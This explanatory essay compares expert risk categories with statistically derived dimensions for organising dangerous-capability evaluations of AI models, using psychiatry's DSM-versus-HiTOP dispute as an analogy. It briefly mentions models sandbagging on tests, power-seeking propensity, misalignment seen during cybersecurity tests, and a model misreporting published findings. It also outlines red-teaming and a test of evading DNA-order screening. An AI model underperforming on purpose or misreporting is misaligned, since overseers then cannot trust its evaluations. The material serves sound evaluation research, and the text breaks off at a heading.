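# Expert Risk Categories or Data-Driven Dimensions in Dangerous-Capability Evaluation

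## Dangerous-capability evaluations and the ways to organise them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could enable or cause severe harm. The danger may come from a person who asks the model for help with a weapon, or from a model that acts against its developer's wishes. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and some governments run their own. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on the results, although the tests' validity can be difficult to judge.

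Developers mostly organise dangerous-capability evaluations by risk category, a heading that experts chose for one kind of harm, such as biological weapons, cyberattack or automated AI research. Some researchers would instead organise them by dimension, a continuous scale on which every model has a position. They want to recover these scales statistically from models' behaviour or internal activity. Psychiatry has had a comparable argument for decades about whether to classify mental disorders by diagnosis, as its standard manual, the DSM, does, or by dimension, as a rival system called HiTOP has done since 2017. The evidence from psychiatry bears on AI only by analogy.

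### From a test item to a decision

An item is a single question or task, such as why a virus culture failed to grow. Evaluators combine a model's results on many items into a score and read the score as evidence of a capability. They compare the capability with a threshold, the level at which a developer or regulator must act, and then decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind sets up this process. The company defines the capability levels at which misuse could occur, maps each level to a measurable score, and assembles tasks that it believes represent the capability. A low score then supports the argument that the model cannot do the harm and needs no safeguards against it.

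The choice of tasks depends on a threat model, which describes the steps by which an actor could use a model's abilities to cause harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body, describes three common ways to test against a threat model. Developers can compare a new model with an older one that they already consider safe enough. They can test for a bottleneck, a skill such as laboratory technique that experts believe stands between a novice and a weapon. Or they can simulate a large part of the attack, with some novices using the model and others working without it, and measure the uplift, which is how much the model improves what people can do compared with their other resources. The comparison with older models already relies on correlation. Developers use general tests of mathematics and science because scores on them tend to rise with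 scores in specialised fields, which reduces the need to test every dangerous field exhaustively.

Even the first step of combining item results into a score can introduce errors. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined R-Judge, a safety benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its headline score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Of the 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models in the comparison, all of which had some ability to distinguish safe records from unsafe ones.

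A correct score can still be weak evidence of the capability that matters. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, gives results for a virology test on which human experts scored 22%. All four AI models tested scored higher, from 23.8% to 40.7%. The margins of error were six to eight points, so only OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was clearly ahead. Beating experts on virology questions does not establish that a novice with the model could carry out the laboratory work. Low scores are also ambiguous, because a model may have failed a question, refused to answer it, or deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check which of these happened.

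The later links appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the model had CB-1 capabilities, meaning that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. It released Fable 5.1, the version for general use, with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. Anthropic classed its result on manipulation as inconclusive. A variant of the model without safeguards scored in the range associated with the threshold, but the test appeared saturated, with scores too near the top to be informative, and the targets of the persuasion were simulated people.

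An evaluation score does not determine how much risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) separates that judgement from the estimation of risk. An organisation sets its criteria while planning, analysts estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, and the estimate is then compared with the criteria. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (in *AI Act Documents*) requires the companies that sign it to make this comparison. They must define measurable tiers of capability for the main risks, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, and add a safety margin, partly because a test may fail to draw out everything a model can do. They may go ahead with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable.

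An argument may lack support even when there is good evidence for each of its steps. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives a hypothetical case from law. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the materials, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a research tool. Both findings can be true while a fifth of the finished memos omit a decisive precedent, because neither study measured omissions. A biology question set and a separate trial of a company's safeguards could leave a similar gap.

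### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a model can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, say roughly that a model has a capability when it would usually succeed at the task if it tried. A model may know how to teach someone to develop a bioweapon but consistently decline to do so.

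The two call for different mathematics. In the usual statistical model of a test, more capability always improves the chance of success on an item:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the item, a is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500, which have expected values of $10, $15 and $5. A timid model takes the certain $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500, so both miss the option with the highest expected value. Their formula therefore multiplies a rising S-shaped curve by a falling one, which makes success likely only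 within a limited range of risk aversion.

*PropensityBench* (2025) found that a model's general capability was largely unrelated to its propensity to act safely under pressure. The EU's Code lists capabilities, such as offensive cyber skills and long-horizon planning, separately from propensities, such as lawlessness and power-seeking. A third list of risk sources covers a model's circumstances, including its access to tools and the level of human oversight. Anthropic also assesses alignment separately from weapons capability. In its September 2026 card, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low because of how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests.

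Capability and propensity get mixed up during testing because a model's propensity to refuse lowers its capability score, so developers often test a version of the model without safeguards.

### Three choices that the debate often merges

The form of a scheme for organising evaluations (categories or continuous scales), its source (experts or data) and its evidence (behaviour or model internals) are separate choices that can be combined freely. People who argue for dimensions often treat them as a single choice, favouring continuous scales derived statistically from behaviour, while their opponents defend discrete categories written by experts.

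An expert can write a continuous scale. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues did so for risk aversion and three other propensities. They defined levels from −3 to +3 in advance, with examples at each level, and then used a language model to place test items on the scale. The definition of such a scale doesn't depend on how other models scored, whereas methods such as factor analysis extract a dimension from how scores vary together across a particular set of models and tests.

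Statistical methods can also produce discrete classes. Hierarchical clustering joins the most similar tests into groups step by step, and latent class analysis assigns test-takers to a small number of types. A threshold can also divide a continuous scale into levels, so a regulator who needs a yes-or-no answer does not have to assume that the underlying capabilities fall into categories.

Evaluations also differ in the evidence they use. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young distinguish four kinds of assessment, according to whether they assess capability or propensity and whether they examine a model's behaviour or its internals. In March 2026 they judged that practically all the useful ones were behavioural. Six months later, Anthropic analysed its model's internals as one of its checks on whether its alignment assessment was reliable. Researchers who look inside a model can search for a trait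 that experts named beforehand, such as deception, or let an algorithm pick out patterns that nobody has named. Either way, they may find an internal direction, which is a pattern in the model's activity that tracks a trait or behaviour.

### Six tests sorted in two ways

The following example and its numbers are invented. An evaluator has given six tests to forty older models. Experts sort the tests into biology, cyber and AI research. The evaluator calculates how strongly the test scores correlate across the forty models and finds two clusters of tests. The correlations are around 0.8 within each cluster and around 0.3 between clusters. One cluster seems to measure recall of knowledge, and the other seems to measure long independent work. The evaluator then gives all six tests to a new model.

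| Test | Experts' heading | Group by correlation | New model's score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Biology | Recall of knowledge | 84 |
| Cell-culture protocols | Biology | Recall of knowledge | 80 |
| Vulnerability finding | Cyber | Recall of knowledge | 76 |
| Exploit writing | Cyber | Long independent work | 40 |
| Long coding task | AI research | Long independent work | 36 |
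| Replicating a research paper | AI research | Long independent work | 32 |

When its scores are grouped by the experts' categories, the model averages 82 in biology, 58 in cyber and 34 in AI research. From these averages, a reader can tell which areas are most concerning, which specialists to consult and which safeguards to examine. The cyber average is misleading, though, because the model scores well above 58 at finding flaws in software and well below 58 at turning them into working attacks.

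Grouping tests by correlation gives the model 80 for recall and 36 for long independent work. A reader can see that the model knows a great deal but does badly when left to work alone, and can guess how it would do on tests that nobody has run. It would probably do well on a set of chemistry questions and badly on a week-long simulated network intrusion. But the reader can't tell from the recall score whether to worry about a biological virus or malware.

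Both groupings fit the six results, but they differ on the seventh, the intrusion task. The cyber average of 58 suggests a middling performance, while the score for independent work suggests a poor one. Reynolds notes that many descriptions of a success can fit every item in a test but predict different results on the next kind of task, and that adding more items of the old kind may not distinguish between them. The evaluator would have to run the intrusion task to find out which grouping predicts it better.

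The labels on the clusters are guesses as well. Perhaps the three "recall" tests are all short question sets and the other three all give the model a computer and several hours, in which case the correlations may reflect the format of the tests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 real benchmarks. Benchmarks with capability labels such as reasoning and knowledge often correlated as strongly across labels as within them, which counts against grouping tests under such headings. But some benchmarks also correlated more strongly with others of the same design than with others meant to measure the same thing, so correlations alone may not show which abilities the tests measure. The study covered general capability and safety benchmarks, so it is unclear how far these results extend to specialised tests of dangerous capability.

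### Reliability, validity and usefulness

A measurement is reliable if repeating it, or using a second rater, gives the same result. A virology test that gave the same model 84 on Monday and 61 on Tuesday under the same conditions would be unreliable. Reliability is necessary but not enough, because a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically leaving out part of what it should measure (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026).

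A measurement is valid if it captures what its makers say it captures and supports the conclusions people draw from it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats validity as a property of a particular interpretation or use of a score, so the same cell-culture score might support the claim that a model knows the protocols but not the claim that it could coach a novice through them. Three forms of validity matter most here.

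- Content validity, in the definition of *Measuring what Matters* (2025), is whether the tasks represent all the important aspects of the thing in question. A test of cyberattack ability that asks a model to find flaws but never to exploit them falls short.
- Structural validity is whether the evaluation captures the structure of the thing it measures, as *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) puts it. A single cyber score implies that finding and exploiting flaws go together, and in the invented data they do not.
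- Predictive validity is whether a score forecasts performance outside the test, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) ties to real-world deployment. The exploit-writing test has it if models that score higher later succeed more often in authorised attacks on real networks.

A classification is useful if it helps its users communicate and make decisions. Psychiatrists call this clinical utility. For example, the heading "biology" is useful if it helps a result reach the right specialist quickly, even when biology scores overlap statistically with cyber scores.

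### Where the two sides disagree

Supporters of expert categories and supporters of statistical dimensions disagree on four points, two of which are consistency and validity. Consistency concerns whether a second panel of experts would sort the tests and judge the models in the same way, and whether an extracted dimension would still appear with different models or tests. Validity concerns whether the categories or dimensions correspond to anything real in the models and predict what the models will do.

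A set of tests can miss dangers even if each test has good content validity. Experts can list dangers that no model has yet shown, but they may not think of every danger. Analysing correlations between test results can reveal links that no expert expected, though only among existing tests. Some dangers may also not fit any single category, because several moderate abilities can support effective action when a suitable workflow combines them, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues.

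The categories or dimensions also have to be useful to decision makers. A threshold such as "could help a novice make a known weapon" already specifies an actor and a harm. Supporters of data-driven dimensions have to show that a company or regulator could tie a safeguard to a particular score for long independent work, and justify choosing that score.

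## Psychiatry's dispute over diagnoses and dimensions

The Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), published by the American Psychiatric Association (APA), defines the mental disorders that American clinicians diagnose. Researchers, health insurers and public agencies also rely on its labels. Most of the present dispute concerns the form the manual took in 1980, when its third edition, DSM-III, defined disorders by checklists of symptoms.

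### How diagnoses became checklists

By the 1970s, clinicians and scientists needed a way to reach the same diagnosis for the same patient, according to *Meta-Structure in DSM-5 Process* (2011), a Psychiatric News column by the APA's president at the time. To meet that need, the APA adopted checklists of explicit criteria in DSM-III.

Its authors also set aside the causes of each disorder. Psychiatrists held several conflicting theories of mental illness and had little data to help them choose, as the psychiatrist Awais Aftab recounts in *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (Psychiatry at the Margins, 2026). A psychoanalyst and a biologically minded psychiatrist could now use the same checklist even if they disagreed about why the patient was ill.

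Most of the checklists require a patient to have a minimum number of the listed symptoms, usually for a minimum time, and many different combinations qualify. For depression the minimum is five symptoms. Robert Spitzer, who led the work on DSM-III, explained the choice of five by saying that "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much".

*New diagnosis in psychiatry* (McGorry, Hickie and colleagues, 2025) credits explicit criteria with markedly improving reliability, at least in research settings. But agreement between clinicians in ordinary practice is still low, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dueling Diagnoses*, and the field trials of the fifth edition, DSM-5, found poor agreement on some common diagnoses.

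### Different patients with one diagnosis, and one patient with several

Counting symptoms allows very different patients to receive the same diagnosis. If a disorder requires at least five of nine symptoms, patients can meet the criteria in 256 ways, and two patients may share only one symptom. Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) allows far more combinations. DSM-5 sorts its symptoms into four groups and requires at least one of five, one of two, two of seven and two of six. Patients can meet those requirements in 31, 3, 120 and 57 ways, which multiply to 636,120 combinations. Some combinations are far more common than others, but a treatment that works for one group of PTSD patients may still do little for another.

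Most patients also qualify for more than one diagnosis. Steven Hyman, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), said that many people receive five DSM diagnoses when "they have one underlying condition". A person can have two unrelated illnesses, but the diagnoses occur together far more often than chance would predict, which suggests the DSM divides some single problems into several.

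Both problems affect research. Scientists who want a clean study of anxiety often exclude people who also have depression, which leaves them with patients whom clinicians rarely see. The developmental psychologist Koraly Pérez-Edgar calls such participants "unicorns" in the Association for Psychological Science's *Reclassifying Psychopathology*. Researchers also miss people who have too few symptoms for a diagnosis. A study of antisocial personality disorder, for example, could leave out someone whose only symptoms are deceitfulness and a lack of empathy, even though those two alone could cause considerable harm.

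### HiTOP: building upwards from symptoms

A consortium of researchers that formed in 2015 developed the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP). They based the classification on which symptoms tend to occur together.

The researchers begin with symptom reports from many people and calculate how strongly the symptoms vary together. Low mood, loss of pleasure and excessive worry tend to occur together, so they form a dimension called distress. Phobias and other reactions to specific triggers form another, called fear. People with high distress scores also tend to have high fear scores, so the researchers place both under a broader dimension, internalizing, which is one of six spectra. The others are thought disorder, detachment, somatoform problems (bodily complaints), and two forms of externalizing, one marked by poor self-control and the other by antagonism. The spectra also correlate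 with one another, and at the top of the hierarchy is a general factor of psychopathology, the p factor. A patient receives a profile of scores at several levels instead of a list of disorders.

Factor analysis, the main statistical method behind HiTOP, represents each symptom as partly the product of a shared factor. In the simplest version,

x = λf + e

where x is a person's score on a symptom, f is their score on the factor, e is whatever the factor leaves unexplained, and λ is the symptom's loading, the strength of its link to the factor. When the scores are on a standard scale and the unexplained parts are unrelated, two symptoms with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. The analyst looks for the loadings that best reproduce all the observed correlations at once.

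*The Philosophical Foundations of HiTOP*, Aftab's summary in Psychiatry at the Margins of a paper he wrote with members of the consortium, warns against reading f as a hidden cause. Worry, insomnia and fatigue might correlate because one underlying disposition produces all three, or because worry causes insomnia, which causes fatigue, which causes more worry. A factor model can fit either case, because a factor only summarizes what the symptoms share.

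HiTOP also rests on two assumptions, and the evidence for them is uneven. The first is that symptoms vary by degree across the population. Aftab's *An Analysis of Objectivity in the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology* cites a 2020 meta-analysis of studies that tested whether psychological characteristics form separate groups or a continuum. Evidence for a continuum was about five times as common as evidence for separate groups. The second assumption is that the dimensions form a hierarchy. Other arrangements can fit the same correlations equally well, so choosing between them requires additional evidence, such as genetics.

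Clinicians can still make yes-or-no decisions with HiTOP by setting cut-offs for mild, moderate and severe scores, but it is hard to decide where to put them. The risk from high blood pressure climbs steeply beyond a certain point, which gives doctors a reason to start treatment there. Impairment from psychiatric symptoms, by contrast, seems to rise steadily, so the choice of cut-off depends partly on resources and on how much overtreatment people will accept.

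### Forbes and colleagues start again from the symptoms

HiTOP was meant to replace the DSM, but its developers had drawn much of their evidence from correlations between DSM diagnoses. If those diagnoses grouped symptoms badly, HiTOP's dimensions could reflect the same mistake. Miriam Forbes, one of the developers, found this "pretty ironic" and went back to the individual symptoms.

Forbes, Baillie and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstructing Psychopathology*, listed every diagnostic criterion for every disorder in DSM-5. After removing duplicates, they had more than 600 symptoms and wrote a self-report question for each. These were too many for one person to answer, so the team scrambled the questions into surveys of different lengths. 14,762 people took part, and each question received about 7,500 answers.

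The team then randomly divided the participants into a main sample of 11,762 and a hold-out sample of 3,000. They analysed each sample with hierarchical principal components analysis and hierarchical clustering, and looked for groupings that appeared with both methods and in both samples. *Reconstructing Psychopathology* is therefore fairly well protected against groupings produced by one statistical technique or by chance in one sample.

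The upper levels of the new hierarchy closely resembled HiTOP's, but the study also included areas that HiTOP had covered poorly, such as sleep, trauma and dissociation. When the team mapped some DSM disorders onto the hierarchy, a few formed coherent syndromes, while the symptoms of others were spread across it. According to Aftab, major depression, generalized anxiety disorder and PTSD were among the diagnoses that did not emerge as clusters.

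This is good evidence that HiTOP's broad spectra are more than a by-product of the DSM's diagnoses. It is weaker evidence that they are complete, because every question came from the DSM's criteria, so a symptom missing from those criteria could not appear in the results. The criteria may well lack relevant symptoms. When Eiko Fried and colleagues examined 28 symptoms in 3,463 depressed patients, those missing from the DSM's definition of depression were as closely connected to the others as those in it.

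The structure may also depend on who answers. In a separate study of more than 18,000 people aged 11 to 17, Forbes and other colleagues found mostly familiar dimensions. They found no distinct dimension for thought disorder, but they did find one for uncontrollable worry, obsessions and compulsions, which the adult version lacks. Young people may experience symptoms differently, or researchers may have asked them different questions.

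### RDoC: starting from brain and behaviour

NIMH began the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) project from a different starting point. Thomas Insel, then the institute's director, announced weeks before DSM-5 appeared in 2013 that NIMH would shift its research away from DSM categories. He complained that those categories came from experts' interpretations of symptoms, and that symptoms alone seldom indicate the best treatment.

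RDoC researchers begin with a function that both healthy and ill people have, such as responding to a threat. Cuthbert (2020) explains in *The role of RDoC in future classification of mental disorders* that they define each dimension by both observable behaviour and neurobiology. The project groups these functions into six domains: responses to aversive situations, responses to rewards, cognition, social processes, arousal and regulation, and movement. A team studying threat could recruit people with different diagnoses and people with none, then compare their brain circuits, physiology, behaviour and self-reports to find differences in how the threat system works, regardless of diagnosis.

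Biological evidence collected in this spirit sometimes cuts across DSM diagnoses. One research consortium used brain recordings, imaging, eye tracking and cognitive tests to identify three "biotypes" among people with psychosis, which did not match the usual diagnoses but were still discrete groups rather than dimensions.

Few clinicians can use any of this yet. Apart from those for Alzheimer's disease, no biological marker is accurate enough for routine psychiatric diagnosis. RDoC is a research framework, and its supporters do not present it as a diagnostic system. McGorry and colleagues, who include leading figures from both HiTOP and RDoC, write that none of the alternatives to the DSM "is yet fit for purpose".

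### The defence of categories

The most common defence of diagnoses is practical. A doctor has to decide whether to treat, a school whether a child qualifies for special education, and an insurer whether to pay. Maria Oquendo, who chairs the American Psychiatric Association's committee on the future of the DSM, makes this argument in the association's *Mental Health Pathfinders*. She accepts that some of the DSM's boundaries are somewhat arbitrary, but expects categories to remain because a doctor must conclude that a patient either has a disorder or does not, and choose the treatment accordingly.

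That is a strong argument for clear decision rules and a weaker one for the DSM's particular disorders, since cut-offs can supply such rules too. The disorders do have the advantage that clinicians already know them. Many countries also legally require health professionals to report diagnoses using the categories of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases, which closely resemble the DSM's. Any replacement would have to be good enough to justify retraining clinicians and changing these reporting requirements.

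Nassir Ghaemi and Mark Ruffalo defend categories on scientific grounds in Psychiatric Times' *Categories vs Dimensions* (2026). They criticize the DSM harshly, but they attribute its failings to weak science and think its critics are wrong to blame its use of categories. Some medical conditions vary by degree, as high blood pressure does, while others, such as Down syndrome, are either present or absent. They therefore argue that researchers should settle the question one disorder at a time, and they expect dimensions to fit most personality traits and categories to fit schizophrenia and bipolar illness.

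Ghaemi and Ruffalo accuse their opponents of an "overlap fallacy". Stomach ulcers and heart disease can both cause chest pain, but no doctor concludes that they are two ends of one dimension. Ghaemi and Ruffalo argue that schizophrenia and bipolar illness share about a third of their associated genes but differ in the rest. All patients with schizophrenia have psychosis, while roughly half of those with bipolar illness never do. On this view, two conditions are distinct if they differ in most of their features. They also criticise HiTOP for relying almost entirely on which symptoms occur together.

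The point about overlap is sound, and it weakens any argument that infers a single dimension directly from multiple diagnoses. The case for schizophrenia as a category is less secure. Ghaemi and Ruffalo rest it largely on twin studies showing high heritability, but height is also highly heritable, and they list height among the things that vary by degree. Thousands of genetic variants each add a little to the inherited risk for schizophrenia, which looks more like the genetics of height than of Down syndrome.

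### The redesign of the manual

The APA now proposes to keep diagnoses and surround them with other kinds of information. Its Future DSM Strategic Committee, which began work in 2024, published five papers on January 28, 2026. As the American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) sets out, a clinician would record four things:

- the patient's circumstances, including income, culture, daily functioning and quality of life
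- biological factors, as researchers validate ways to measure them
- one or more diagnoses, which could be broad ("psychosis") or specific ("schizophrenia") depending on how much the clinician knows
- symptoms that occur across many disorders, such as anxiety

One of the papers gives the example of a patient with prolonged grief disorder, PTSD and alcohol use disorder. The clinician would record all three with severity ratings and add the patient's low income, threatened job and history of childhood abuse. A brain scan showing an overactive amygdala would go under biology. Anxiety would go in the fourth part, even though the patient has no separate anxiety diagnosis.

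Psychiatric Times' *Is a New DSM Necessary, and How Should It Look?* points out that the arrangement has a precedent in the separate axes of DSM-IV, which the APA dropped in DSM-5. DSM-5 already contained some dimensional measures, but they were in a back section that many readers took to be optional. The committee wants to avoid repeating that.

Critics doubt that the changes go deep enough. Aftab notes that researchers use "dimension" in at least three senses. It can mean any score that runs from low to high, a score whose parts correlate with one another, or one that is also distinct from other dimensions in a larger structure. HiTOP is meant to meet the third and most demanding definition, whereas the DSM has so far used only the first. Aftab wants the APA to include HiTOP in an appendix. Psychiatric Times' *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes* (2026) objects that the committee has largely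 ignored whether the diagnoses are valid at all.

The proposals are still plans. According to Michigan Public (2026), the APA had set no strict timeline in January, but it intended to turn the manual into an online document with more frequent updates. It also had not settled on a name. By June the committee's vice chair, Jonathan Alpert, was telling a conference that "Scientific" would replace "Statistical", according to Psychiatric Times' *New Name, New Path for Psychiatry* (2026). In October the APA was still planning the new edition, according to Sears's *Is It Time to Rethink Psychiatry's Diagnostic Bible?* (2026). Meanwhile, clinicians continue to use DSM-5-TR, a 2022 revision of the text, and to propose additions to its successor. Mirhom (2026), in *Should Postpartum Psychosis Be Included in the DSM?*, argues for adding postpartum psychosis.

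### From patients to AI models

At least one researcher has borrowed psychiatric classification for AI. In *Model Medicine*, Jeong (2026) argues that doctors and AI engineers both must diagnose faults in complex systems whose inner states they can't observe directly. In *M-CARE*, Jeong (2026) turns this idea into a standard case report with 13 sections, four axes modelled on those of earlier DSM editions, and five categories of disorder. One proposed disorder is a reluctance to ask clarifying questions. The categories are based on presumed causes, whereas DSM-III avoided classifying disorders by cause because psychiatrists could not agree on the causes.

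The 20 cases in *M-CARE* show that one format can accommodate varied reports of AI misbehaviour, but not that the five categories are correct or that other evaluators would apply them the same way. Only one case rests on a controlled experiment, and no independent team has replicated any of them. In that experiment, instructions overrode a model's default tendency to cooperate in games, strongly in a trust game but hardly at all in chess. *Model Medicine* is also preliminary, and Jeong describes its treatment framework as entirely theoretical. Both papers deal mainly with propensities, so they offer little guidance on how to sort capability tests.

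For dangerous-capability evaluation, the comparison with psychiatry is an analogy between the parts that people and concepts play in each field.

| Psychiatry | AI evaluation | Difficulty in both fields |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Risk category | One heading may cover very different cases |
| Symptom | Item | Statistics can only organise what someone chose to record |
| Clinician | Evaluator | Two experts may judge the same case differently |
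| Insurer or court | Regulator | A yes-or-no decision has to rest on evidence that varies by degree |

Both complaints about the DSM have counterparts in AI evaluation. Two models with the same cyber score could differ as much as two patients with PTSD, because the score averages several skills and a model can be strong in one and weak in another, as in the earlier example of six tests. A model could also cross the thresholds for biology, cyber and AI research together. Evaluators would then face Hyman's question: whether they had found three separate capabilities or one general ability measured three times.

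The analogy is much weaker for the data. Forbes had thousands of answers to every question, whereas Desai and colleagues, in the benchmark study described earlier, had 53 models. With 53 independent test-takers, an observed correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true value from about 0.03 to 0.53. With several thousand, the range narrows to roughly 0.27 to 0.33. AI models are also not independent, because many descend from the same base model or were trained on another model's outputs, so 53 of them may provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent models. Evaluators have some advantages over psychiatrists, though. They can run the same model through a test a hundred times, change one instruction and run it again, or examine its internal activity in detail.

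AI models also change faster than human psychology is likely to. Developers redesign them every few months, and a redesign can change which abilities go together. Suppose that general science scores have predicted virology scores in every model so far. That pattern may fail if a developer removes virology papers from the training data. It may also fail if a developer trains heavily on virology, which is more dangerous because the model would then be better at virology than its general science scores predict.

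The two fields also differ in who suffers the harm. A psychiatric diagnosis usually concerns distress or impairment in the patient, while a dangerous-capability evaluation concerns harm to people who may never have used the model. Whether a model's knowledge of viruses leads to an epidemic depends on who can access it, what laboratory equipment they have, and how quickly health authorities respond. Analyzing how the models' test scores correlate can't recover those facts, because the scores don't contain them, so people who know about laboratories and epidemics have to supply them.

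## The case for risk categories defined by experts

Experts build a risk category by starting with a harm and working backwards to a test. They describe the outcome they want to prevent, such as a deliberately caused epidemic, and ask who might try to cause it. They list the steps this person or group would have to complete and look for the ones where most attempts would fail. Evaluators then choose tasks that represent those steps, and the developer sets a threshold at the capability level where a model would get the actor past them.

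The wording of a threshold often preserves this reasoning. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* lists the company's "High" thresholds. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the help must go beyond what that person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

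An example with invented numbers shows why bottlenecks get so much attention. Suppose an attack has four steps, and a novice who reaches each one completes it with probability 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8. The chance of completing all four is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8, or about 6%. Model A makes success certain on the three easy steps but doesn't help with the hard one, which raises the overall chance to 10%. Model B helps only with the hard step, raising its probability from 0.1 to 0.5 and the overall chance to 32%. The novice's average success rate across the four steps is 0.775 with either model. An evaluator has to know which step stops most novices to see that Model B is about three times as dangerous.

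### Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic has worked backwards in this way twice for chemical and biological weapons. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets one threshold for known weapons (CB-1) and another for novel ones (CB-2).

A model crosses the CB-1 threshold if it could significantly help a person or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

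CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The team already has ordinary technical skill but lacks a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, to take it from designing a new weapon to using it. A model crosses CB-2 if it can take the specialist's place in work on weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic asks whether the team would have needed the specialist if the best AI models available were those of 2023, presumably so that help from newer models does not become part of the baseline.

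The tests differ because the bottlenecks differ. For CB-1, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two long virology tasks that required planning complex work from beginning to end. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, more than twice the human experts' average. Anthropic also tested whether the model could get around the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. It met every criterion for one target out of ten, while even the lower level of concern requires all ten. Anthropic plans to retire this test because it doubts that a good score means the design would work biologically.

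For CB-2, Anthropic looked for a specialist's skills. Mythos 5.1 received measurements of some RNA sequences without being told where they came from, and had to predict how other sequences would perform and design better ones. Dyno Therapeutics, which supplied the test, had already given it to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. The model scored above the 75th percentile of this group in both prediction and design. It also had to predict which modified versions of a harmless virus, used to deliver gene therapy, would assemble correctly. Relying on its own reasoning, it did better than a basic application of a specialised protein model.

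Mythos 5.1 reached the notable mark on both automated tests for CB-2, yet Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed the threshold. The company regards these tests as necessary but not sufficient, and it gave more weight to exercises with people. The model also did well in one of these exercises, in which five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the generalists' plans from those of specialists in plant disease, and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

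The evidence that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2 came mainly from red teaming, in which people probe a model by trying to get dangerous help from it. The participants found that the model seldom produced new ideas and accepted weak plans until someone challenged them. It sometimes misreported the findings of published studies, and some of its figures were guesses. Catching these errors required the expertise that a CB-2 model would have to replace. The experts' ratings varied, but none rated the model at the level of a world-leading specialist.

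The RNA result shows how a threat model changes the meaning of a score. On its own, the result suggests that the model rivals top professionals. But CB-2 concerns a longer task with many chances to go wrong, so Anthropic had a reason to give the result less weight.

The drawback is that the verdict depends heavily on judgement. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But it objects that the finding relies on subjective ratings from perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. It also suggests that the RNA test may have understated the model's ability, because the human participants had resources worth an estimated two to ten times as much as the model's. The reviewers want Anthropic to recruit more experts, and also want new automated tests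 aimed at the bottlenecks.

It is also unclear how much more a model would have to do to cross the CB-2 threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic called its CB-2 decision on an earlier model, Mythos 5, "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In November it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but asks, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), what result would have led to a different one. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days. The figure for Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, was 8.4 days. Nobody has said whether 30 days, or 100, would be enough to cross CB-2.

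### The lists that developers and lawmakers use

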